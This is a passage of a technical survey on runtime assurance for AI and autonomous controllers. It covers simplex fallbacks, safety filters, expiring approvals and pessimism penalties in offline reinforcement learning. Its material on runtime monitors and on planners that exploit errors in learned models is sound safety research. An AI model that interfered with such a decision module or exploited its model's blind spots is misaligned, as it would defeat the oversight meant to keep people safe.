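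Researchers can also prevent a planner from relying on cooperation at all. In the simulations for *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 people avoid each other but ignore the robot, so a planner that expects them to make way will collide. But the simulated area is 12 metres square, so there are only 0.14 people per square metre, far fewer than in the crowds where the cafeteria robots failed. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report tests at controlled densities or at densities beyond those used in development. It is therefore unclear whether those robots would keep moving safely in a denser crowd.

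## Proving only that a safe fallback stays within reach

A verifier can avoid predicting a whole journey by proving, at every step, that the system could still end the journey safely. Most of the proof then concerns the fallback, a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the verifier can no longer show that the main system is safe. Engineers choose the fallback, so its behavior is much easier to predict than a capable AI's. This approach avoids much of the prediction error that builds up over long plans, but the main system can go only where the fallback could still bring it to safety.

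### One more second, then brake

Suppose an AI system is driving a delivery van at 10 metres per second towards a closed barrier that may open in time. The fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. From speed $v$, braking at rate $b$ takes $v^2/2b$ metres, which is 10 metres here. Once a second, the AI proposes to keep going, and the verifier checks whether the van could still stop before the barrier after one more second of driving.

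| Distance to the barrier | Distance after one more second | Braking distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 25 m | 10 m | Continue |
| 25 m | 15 m | 10 m | Continue |
| 15 m | 5 m | 10 m | Refuse and brake, stopping 5 m short |

The verifier never has to predict when the barrier will open or what the AI will propose next.

Engineers call this design the simplex architecture. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a verified fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. In the paper, a state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The module must switch to the fallback if the proposed command could cause harm before the next check or leave the system in an unrecoverable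 state at that check.

Safety then follows by induction. From a recoverable state, every command the module accepts leads to another recoverable state, and when it refuses a command, a fallback takes over and keeps the system safe. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe however long it runs, although each check covers only one step.

The fallback's own proof does have to cover the indefinite future. This is easy for the van, because a stationary van stays where it is. For systems that keep moving, Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function $h$ of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies, under the fallback,

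$$\dot h(x) \ge -\sigma(h(x)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0)=0$. As $h$ falls towards zero, the rate at which it may keep falling also shrinks to zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. The certificate may cover only some of the recoverable states, however, and the module then switches earlier than it needs to.

### Fallbacks that nobody has verified in advance

Proving that a fallback always works can be hard, so Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check each fallback plan while the system runs. Each step goes as follows:

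1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, which nobody has verified either, adds a sequence of commands meant to bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks that the whole sequence is safe, and that the system could repeat the last command forever without harm. If the model is uncertain, the check covers every state the system might reach.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If not, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

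The induction now applies to the stored plan. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. After a safe plan's first command runs, the rest of the plan is still safe. If a check takes too long, the module continues with the stored plan. People have to trust the module, the model and the initial plan, but neither controller. They must also stop the controllers from interfering with the module, for example by running them on separate hardware.

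A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. The main controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, if the second controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and if the module accepts every safe plan. A poor second controller therefore makes the system less useful but no less safe.

Tests of the black-box architecture used simulated F-16s that start around a circle and fly towards its centre. The second controller consisted of neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system that engineers had analysed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, although the required separation was 1,500 feet. The architecture kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe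 but kept all the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the architecture was less cautious, allowing a separation of 1,600 feet and much straighter routes. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. Such a small margin is acceptable only because the requirement was already three times the 500 feet that defines a near collision, which leaves room for errors in the model.

### Changing a command as little as possible

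The simplex architecture replaces an unsafe command completely, but a smaller change may be enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe safety filters, which turn the main controller's desired command $u_{\text{des}}$ into the closest safe one:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\| \quad \text{such that the next state is recoverable.}$$

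When the van is 15 metres from the barrier, the simplex fallback brakes at the full 5 metres per second squared. A filter would brake at only 2.2 for the next second. The van would then be moving at 7.8 metres per second with 6.1 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop, so it would have to brake fully unless the barrier had opened.

A state can satisfy every safety rule and still be unrecoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but certainly will. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the recoverable set for a fallback $\pi_b$ that has $T$ seconds to act:

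$$\mathcal R = \{x \in \mathcal C : \pi_b \text{ keeps the system in } \mathcal C \text{ for } T \text{ seconds and ends in } \mathcal S_0\}.$$

$\mathcal C$ is the set of states the specification allows, and $\mathcal S_0$ is a smaller set in which the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. For the van, $\mathcal S_0$ contains the states where it is stopped in front of the barrier.

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the idea to conversation. In its hypothetical example, an AI is about to give advice that could lead someone to put the wrong bowl in a microwave, and the filter changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl, which is more useful than refusing to answer. But such a filter needs a model of what people will do with the advice, and the "closest" safe sentence is less clearly defined than the closest safe braking force.

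### When the fallback is weak

A filter is limited by what its fallback can guarantee. Suppose the van can see 30 metres ahead, and an obstacle could be just beyond that. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it can travel at about 13 metres per second and still stop in time. If the road may be icy and the engineer can guarantee only 1 metre per second squared, the limit falls to 6.8 metres per second. The verifier now needs a conservative model of the fallback instead of the whole journey, but it must still assume the weaker braking whenever it cannot rule out ice, so the van drives slowly on dry roads too.

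A filter can also block safe actions because it checks the fallback at the wrong moment. Kim and colleagues compared three filters in two simulations. The first had a robot in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway kept coming through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to drive into a pocket in the side wall. The second had a car on a motorway with its own lane clear and a lane change as its fallback. Model predictive shielding checks whether the fallback could take over after one more update. A backup control barrier function adjusts each command to keep the fallback available. Gatekeeper searches for any later moment when the fallback could safely take over.

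| Filter | Main controller's share of steps in the hallway | Reached the end of the hallway? | Main controller's share of steps on the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, it let the obstacle pass once and then left for the goal, because the filter had found a later time when it could safely switch to the fallback. However, this search could require a prediction covering 22 seconds in the hallway, because gatekeeper looked up to 10 seconds ahead for a switching time and then checked 12 seconds of the fallback. That was possible with an obstacle that moved regularly, but it would not be possible in a dense crowd.

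### Counting contacts and refusals together

A filter that never lets a robot move prevents every collision the robot could cause, so an experiment has to measure task performance as well as safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured both in a simulated maze. A planner used a learned world model to steer a ball to a goal, and a block appeared in a different place in each run. The fallback was to brake. Each learned filter judged actions from a compressed summary of the camera images and the ball's motion. The researchers used separate data to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

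| Information available to the filter | Runs in which it braked | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact with a wall or the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Exact state of the ball and block | 50% | 74% | 3% |
| The planner's own summary | 79% | 39% | 4% |
| The planner's summary, retrained with safety labels | 81% | 32% | 1% |
| A separate summary trained only for safety | 57% | 72% | 7% |

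The first two percentage columns count the 109 runs in which the ball could reach the goal, and the last counts all 150.

The planner's summary caused so many refusals because it left out the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter using the planner's summary gave both scenes the same verdict in every pair, while the filter using the separate summary told them apart in 86% of pairs. Both filters accepted about 2% of all hazards, but the one using the planner's summary accepted 15% of the hazards the block caused, so a low average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of hazard.

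On recorded actions, the filter with the separate summary refused 16% of safe actions, and the one with the planner's summary refused 30%. When the researchers lowered the permitted miss rate from 2% to 0.2%, these figures rose to 28% and 67%, so better information reduced the number of safe actions lost to caution but did not eliminate the loss. In the planner's runs, the separate summary also led to more contacts than the other filters, mostly with walls. The researchers set the thresholds using random actions, so the 2% limit is not guaranteed to hold for actions that a planner chooses. They also tested only one maze and one world model.

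A safety filter can intervene often without greatly reducing performance. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) examines a pilot who shares control with automatic assistance that develops faults. The filter was active 67–100% of the time during the faults. Without the filter, the faults increased tracking error, the gap between the intended and actual path, by 8–77% compared with the pilot flying alone. With the filter, the error stayed within 14% of the pilot's own, and in the worst fault it was 13% lower. A filter that constantly makes small corrections can reduce performance less than one that seldom acts but stops the task when it does.

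### Approval that expires

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar rule for whole AI systems, which would be approved for a limited time and renewed only after fresh verification. Shorter approval periods make each proof easier, but the proof must also cover the handover to a safe mode if the approval lapses. If approval for a grid controller ends at midnight, the proof must show that the safe mode can take over from any state the grid may be in then. Ammann points out that shorter periods also leave less time to complete the next proof, so the best length depends on the application.

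Renewal removes uncertainty about the present, because each proof can start from fresh measurements instead of a prediction made weeks earlier. Small risks still add up, however. With a 0.1% chance of model error each hour, thirty daily approvals give the same 49% guarantee for the month as a single 30-day approval, unless the operator uses new evidence to lower the chance of error.

Ammann argues that guarantees would be useful even if they covered only short periods. In her account of black-box simplex, the verifier has to check about two steps ahead, far enough to hand over before the main controller leaves the recoverable set. This short horizon is enough for the main controller, but the fallback still needs a proof with no time limit, which is why Mehmood and colleagues check that the last command can repeat forever. So short guarantees are enough when the fallback leads quickly to a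 state with a simple, harmless future.

### Harm that appears after the check

Some actions do harm long after the system seems to have returned to safety. Suppose an AI system runs a water-treatment plant and saves money by making the water slightly more acidic. The verifier checks that lead levels will stay acceptable for a week and that the fallback can restore the old acidity. The plant passes every weekly check for two months, while the water dissolves the mineral layer that keeps lead from the pipes out of the water. Restoring the old acidity once lead appears in the water does not bring the layer back.

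The definition of a recoverable state covers this harm, since it requires safety from then on. The check missed the harm because the model's state did not include the thickness of the layer. If the state included it, the verifier could refuse any change that thinned the layer too far, even though the lead would not appear for weeks. But the modeller has to know about the layer first, and more frequent renewal would not reveal it if the inspectors measured only lead. Even a complete model would not supply a fallback once an AI system has published information, because no later action can take it back. The verifier would have to judge all the consequences before publication.

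### When there is nowhere to stop

An aircraft's fallback has to be a manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a turn in May 2016. As the aircraft dived, its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The manoeuvre gained time, but someone still had to land the aircraft.

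For groups of aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in separate circles until people can intervene. Their simulated aircraft could do this forever, but real ones run out of fuel. An aircraft with fuel for 50 minutes that is 30 minutes from a runway can circle for only 20. Once the model includes fuel, the aircraft can leave the recoverable set just by waiting, so the fallback has to include a landing.

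Electricity grids also have to keep working while control passes to the fallback. In the small grid that Damare and colleagues studied, the fallback is a conventional controller that keeps the power on by regulating voltage as the load changes. They report that switching to it kept the grid safe even when attacks made the neural network controller misbehave. But a voltage controller cannot supply energy that the grid does not have. If local sources can deliver 500 kW and demand rises to 600 kW, the operator has to draw on a reserve or disconnect customers. If the specification forbids disconnections, the verifier must stop the AI from selling the batteries' charge in the afternoon unless enough will remain for the highest evening demand in the model. Raising that maximum means leaving more charge unused in the batteries.

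## Pessimism penalties in reinforcement learning

Every method so far has needed a limit on what can happen, such as the estimate of the highest evening demand on which the battery reserve depends. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by maximising a reward, designers can use a softer form of caution. They subtract a pessimism penalty from an action's estimated value in proportion to the uncertainty about its effects. They can then adjust the level of caution with a single number, the penalty per unit of uncertainty, but they usually give up the proof that the chosen action is safe.

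### Learning from a fixed dataset

Most of this work concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from a fixed set of recorded actions and their results. A hospital, for example, has records of past treatments but can't let a computer try out doses on patients. Stern and Juba's planning agent also learned from records alone, but it used an action only where the records showed that the action would succeed. An offline learner may use an action without such evidence if its estimates look good enough.

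The obvious way to choose an action from recorded data is to estimate each action's value and pick the highest. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why this can fail even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose a system has ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the results of individual trials have a standard deviation of 1. The records contain 100 trials of each of nine actions and a single trial of the tenth. The nine well-tested averages will be close to 0, but the tenth could easily be 1 or −1. The system will pick the tenth action about 44% of the time, and when it does, its estimate of that action's value will average about 0.9. The chosen action's estimate is usually too high because an action is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

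A planner that searches a learned model has many more chances to make this mistake, because it can combine steps whose results the model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with a planner that treated its learned model as accurate. For three of the four robots, performance in the simulator could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improving the policy in the learned model.

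### How much to subtract

Consider two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. Action A has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials, and action B scored 0.9 in its only trial. A pessimistic system ranks them by

$$\hat\mu(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average reward, $n(a)$ the number of trials and $c$ the level of caution. The formula uses the square root because the random error in an average shrinks at that rate.

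| $c$ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.70 | B |
| 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | A |

One trial is too little evidence to tell whether B is worth 0.9 or 0.3. Setting $c$ to 1 loses 0.3 every time the system acts if the true value is 0.9, and setting $c$ to 0.2 loses the same amount if it is 0.3.

The designer can use probability theory to choose $c$ after deciding how often the estimates may be wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from the true mean, both estimates are within $c/\sqrt{n}$ of the truth with 95% probability if $c$ is about 1.48. The inequality guarantees only a 46% probability at $c = 1$ and gives no guarantee at $c = 0.2$.

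### What the theory promises

Jin and colleagues build their theory on a margin of this kind. They call $\Gamma$ an uncertainty quantifier if, with a chosen probability, every estimate is within $\Gamma$ of the true value. When that holds, the system's chosen action $\hat a$ compares with any other action $a$ as follows:

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a) - \Gamma(a) \;\ge\; \mu(a) - 2\Gamma(a).$$

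The middle inequality holds because the system picked the highest penalised estimate, and the outer two hold because no estimate is off by more than $\Gamma$. With $c = 1.48$, the system chooses A. If B is better, the bound allows a loss of up to 2.96, which is vacuous when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the system had chosen a third option over the well-tested A, it could have fallen short of A by at most 0.30.

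For plans of several steps, the method works backwards from the last step and subtracts $\Gamma_h$ at each step $h$. Its total loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is then at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\bigr].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions of the best policy, so the bound is small if the records cover what that policy would do, even if they cover nothing else. If they do, and rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better on these problems from the same data. The guarantee holds only if the records come from the environment in which the system will act and that environment does not change.

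The theory allows a smaller penalty that is still valid. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties based only on the largest possible variation "overly pessimistic". A penalty based on the variation in the records can be smaller for an action whose results vary little between trials.

### Penalising a learned model

A walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its designers can't count trials as in the two-action example. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, estimate uncertainty with a learned model instead. They train several neural networks on the records to predict the next state and reward. The policy then practises on short imagined runs that start from recorded states, and it learns from the penalised reward

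$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the estimated error of the model and $\lambda$ sets the level of caution.

If $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, a policy's penalised return in the model is at most its true return. Yu and colleagues use this to prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \bigl[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\bigr],$$

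where $J$ is the true return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ the total discounted uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets in the model. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

The $\lambda$ the proof requires can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities lowers the reward by about as much as the maximum for one step. Nobody can measure the model's true error away from the data, so Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any of their networks predicts, which they say "lacks theoretical guarantees", and choose $\lambda$ by trial and error.

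MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, divides states and actions into known and unknown. An action is known if the model's error there is provably below a limit. Any unknown action leads to an extra state, HALT, which the system can never leave:

$$\hat P_p(\cdot \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown,}\\ \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

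Every step in HALT earns $-\kappa$, a large negative reward. MOPO and MOReL differ when a valuable goal lies just beyond the data. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 10 by taking three uncertain steps. If MOPO subtracts a penalty of 2 for each step, the route is still worth 4, but MOReL sends the robot to HALT at the first step.

MOReL's loss depends mainly on how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. With a discount factor of 0.99, first taking one after 500 steps adds less than 1% of the full range of possible returns to the bound on the loss, while taking one after 10 steps adds 90%. The practical version can't prove that an action is known, so it trains four networks and treats an action as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold the designer has to set.

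*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule but gives a reward of 0 after the run ends. This is pessimistic only if the expected total reward from continuing is above 0. If every step has a negative reward, ending the run may appear better than continuing.

### Penalising unusual actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does without a model of the environment. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and it adds a term to the usual training objective:

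$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr) + \text{prediction error}.$$

The added term lowers the estimated values of actions that the new policy $\pi$ favours and raises those of actions in the dataset $D$. Under mild conditions, the resulting estimates for the actions that the policy takes are, on average, no higher than their true values.

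*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the size of this underestimate in the ideal case. For a policy that always takes one action, the underestimate is proportional to $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is that action's share of the records in that state. In the two-action example, $1/p - 1$ is 0.01 for A and 100 for B. Because the penalty depends on shares, it would be the same with 10,000 trials of A and 100 of B, even though B's value would then be fairly well known. The designer has to lower $\alpha$ to take advantage of the extra data.

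This also means that adding poor data can raise the penalty on good actions, because they then make up a smaller share of the records. An expert action has a penalty factor of 1 if it makes up half the records and 9 if it makes up a tenth. When the 2021 paper mixed expert runs of two simulated robots with random behaviour, conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share grew.

### Early experiments and the search for the right penalty

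Researchers mostly compare these methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO with and without its penalty on two of these datasets and on two tasks that differed from those in the recorded data. The table gives average rewards instead of D4RL scores.

| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
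|---|---|---|
| Cheetah runs, as in the records | 6,406 | 6,409 |
| Two-legged robot walks, as in the records | 1,916 | 1,421 |
| Cheetah jumps, after records of running | 4,017 | −981 |
| Four-legged robot runs at 30 degrees, after records of running straight | 2,531 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference to the running cheetah, but it was decisive when the task required behavior that the data did not cover. The four-legged robot still did fairly well when running at a 45-degree angle, but at 90 degrees it scored −503 because the penalty could not replace missing information about running sideways.

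Relying too much on the data can also lower performance. In a simulation of HIV treatment, MOPO scored 13,485 using records from the early training of another system, while a system that could experiment freely scored 25,716.

MOPO scored 24 on a dataset that mixed expert and mediocre runs of a one-legged robot called Hopper, while copying the recorded actions scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the records contain it, although in theory a well-tuned penalty should lead only to safe improvements.

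Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that much of the problem came from the settings. Yu and colleagues had mostly tried penalty weights of 1 and 5. Lu and colleagues tried a wider range of weights and also varied the uncertainty measure, the number of networks and the length of the imagined runs. The best weights for the 12 D4RL datasets ranged from 0.21 to 39, and the average score rose from 34 to 65. For the Hopper data, the best weight was 39, with imagined runs of 43 steps instead of 5, and the score rose from 25 to 106. Because several settings changed at once, the gains cannot all be attributed to the penalty weight.

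After tuning, MOPO also matched the average score of 64 that Kidambi and colleagues reported for MOReL, although their result came from a newer version of the data. How well the designer tunes the method may therefore matter more than whether it uses a gradual penalty or a HALT state.

Lu and colleagues found the best settings by testing policies in the simulator. Offline learning is supposed to make such experiments unnecessary, and a hospital could not try dozens of levels of caution on its patients. When Lu and colleagues instead used a single rule to adjust the penalty weight automatically on every dataset, the average score was 49, which is probably closer to what a designer could expect without trial runs.

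### Whether estimated uncertainty tracks error

A penalty works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues tested whether it is in two ways. They trained models on one dataset and measured the models' errors on data from other policies. They then trained policies without a penalty, picked the five that exploited the model most, and replayed their imagined steps in the simulator to see what would really have happened. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error, where 1 means that ranking the steps by either one gives the same order.

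| Uncertainty measure | Cheetah, other data | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread, including predicted noise | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| One network compared with the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

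The best measures are informative, but for the cheetah they became less reliable on the policies that exploited the model, where a penalty is most needed. When Lu and colleagues used the measures to find the 1% of steps with the largest errors, the best one had an average precision of 0.27. Roughly three in four flagged steps were false alarms, compared with 99 in 100 for steps picked at random.

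Averages like these can hide errors that all the networks share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as a measure of what a model does not know because it has too little data. But the networks learn from the same records, so they can all learn the same mistake. If $f_i$ is the prediction of network $i$, $\bar f$ the average prediction and $f$ the truth, then

$$\text{average of } (f_i - f)^2 = (\bar f - f)^2 + \text{average of } (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

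Disagreement measures only the last term. Suppose the delivery van brakes from 10 metres per second, every recorded stop took place on a dry road, and the sensors do not report ice. All the networks predict a stopping distance of 10 metres, so their disagreement is close to zero. On ice that allows braking at only 1 metre per second squared, the van needs 50 metres. A larger $\lambda$ would not help, because it would multiply a number close to zero.

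In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list MOPO among the defences against model errors but argue that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a system is safe. In their example, a robot's internal state no longer includes a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. Disagreement between networks would not reveal the obstacle if the networks all worked from the same incomplete state.

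### A penalty does not limit the probability of harm

Even with a perfect uncertainty estimate, a penalised reward does not guarantee safety. Suppose the van can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route has a 5% chance of a crash, and its reward is 10 without a crash and −100 with one, so its expected reward is $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$. The slow route never leads to a crash and has a reward of 4. If thousands of trips have established these figures, the uncertainty is close to zero, and the van takes the fast route whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a crash per trip, the van violates it on every trip.

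To get a guarantee, the designer has to apply the margin to the probability of harm. If $\hat p(a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ causes harm and $\tau$ the highest probability that the specification tolerates, the verifier can pass the action when

$$\hat p(a) + \Gamma(a) \le \tau.$$

This limits real harm only if $\Gamma$ is a valid bound on the error, and ensemble disagreement is not. A valid bound can require a lot of evidence before the verifier can pass an action. After 100 independent trials without a crash, a designer can be 95% confident only that the crash probability is below about 3%, so the verifier still can't pass the action under a 1% limit.

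### Doing without the penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether a penalty is the best way to get good performance. Their paper, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, starts with an example of two slot machines. The data contain only plays of one machine, which pays out half the time. A learner with a large enough penalty never tries the other machine, however good it is.

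Their Bayesian alternative treats each network in an ensemble as a possible version of the world and maximises the average return over all of them, whereas a robust Markov decision process maximises the worst-case return. The policy remembers what has happened so far, so it can try the unknown machine and then settle on the better one. Suppose it has 100 plays and needs ten to find out which is better. If the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time, the Bayesian learner wins about 90 plays and the pessimistic one wins 50. If the unknown machine pays out 10% of the time, the Bayesian learner wins about 46, only four fewer than the pessimistic one.

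Removing the penalty brings back the problem of overestimated values. Ni and colleagues reduce it with long imagined runs. A learner that imagines $H$ steps values an action at

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat r_j + \gamma^H \hat Q,$$

where $\hat r_j$ are the rewards the model predicts and $\hat Q$ is the learned value of everything after the run ends. Overestimation mostly enters through $\hat Q$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, $\hat Q$ has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 250.

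The model's errors build up over long runs, so the method, NEUBAY, still uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop. It ends an imagined run when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, then uses $\hat Q$ to estimate the return from the remaining steps. Most of the resulting runs were far longer than usual, often between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recorded data, the average D4RL score for the walking and running robots dropped from 80 to 23. This seemingly more cautious threshold made the learner rely on inflated values of $\hat Q$.

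They also put penalties of different sizes back into the method. These are the average scores:

| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, the same robots with narrower data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

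On D4RL, a small penalty barely changed the average score and a large one lowered it a lot. But a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106 on one Hopper dataset and from 25 to 48 on another, so the right amount depends on the data. The comparison is also biased towards having no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without one. Like most researchers in the field, they tuned them by testing policies in the simulator.

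NEUBAY set a new best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. It averaged 80 on D4RL, close to the best pessimistic method's 84, but 29 in the mazes, where the best model-based alternative averaged 65. It did best on poor data, with few good actions to copy, and worst on data from a narrow range of behaviour. These scores are average rewards in simulation. They don't make long plans easier to verify, because worst-case errors can still grow with every step.

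The slot machine example also makes experimenting look low-risk, because a bad play loses at most one payout. Suppose instead that the untested action is charging every car on the street during a heatwave. If most of the networks predict that the transformer will cope, a learner that maximises the average return may try it. A single failure could burn out the transformer, and the learner would have no later chance to recover the loss.

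## Caution across competing hypotheses

A designer can choose a level of caution between averaging over all hypotheses and guarding against every one by deciding how improbable a hypothesis must be before the system ignores it. This requires a probability for each hypothesis, which the uncertainty sets used in robust planning do not need.

### Four explanations for a warm transformer

Suppose the transformer has run slightly warm all week and a hot night is coming. The controller could charge all 40 cars, 20 of them or 10, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance that the transformer fails. A Bayesian system starts with a prior weight for each hypothesis about the transformer. It multiplies this by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the temperatures since recorded, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In this example, the resulting posterior weights and chances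 of failure are:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | 40 cars | 20 cars | 10 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy transformer | 80% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Dusty cooling fins | 15% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Worn insulation | 4% | 8% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Loose connection | 1% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.90% | 0.28% | 0.09% |

All three plans pass when the risk is averaged across the hypotheses. If the weights are right and a company charges every car on 1,000 such streets, about nine transformers will fail, which is within the limit, but about eight of those will be on the 200 streets where something is wrong. The average also depends on small weights that are hard to estimate. If the loose connection had a weight of 3% and the healthy transformer 78%, the average for 40 cars would be 1.3%, and the plan would exceed the limit.

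A more cautious system ignores every hypothesis whose weight is below a cut-off and requires a plan to pass under all the others.

| Cut-off | Hypotheses retained | Worst case, 40 cars | Worst case, 20 cars | Worst case, 10 cars | Most cars it may charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 40 |
| 10% | 2 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 2% | 3 | 8% | 3% | 0.5% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0 |

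The last useful plan fails the safety check when the cut-off falls to 1%, because the system must then consider the possibility of a loose connection. With a cut-off of 2%, it ignores that possibility and may charge ten cars, although the chance of failure is 5% if the connection is loose. Ignoring hypotheses can add no more than their total weight to the average chance of harm. If every retained hypothesis puts the chance of harm at 1% or less and the ignored ones have a total weight of 1%, the average chance is at most about 2%.

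New evidence can make a rejected plan acceptable without a change to the cut-off. Suppose a thermal camera image looks normal 95% of the time when a connection is sound and 20% of the time when it is loose. A normal image then reduces the weight on the loose-connection hypothesis from 1% to about 0.2%. A system with a cut-off of 0.5% can now ignore that hypothesis and charge ten cars.

### Finding a cautious but plausible hypothesis

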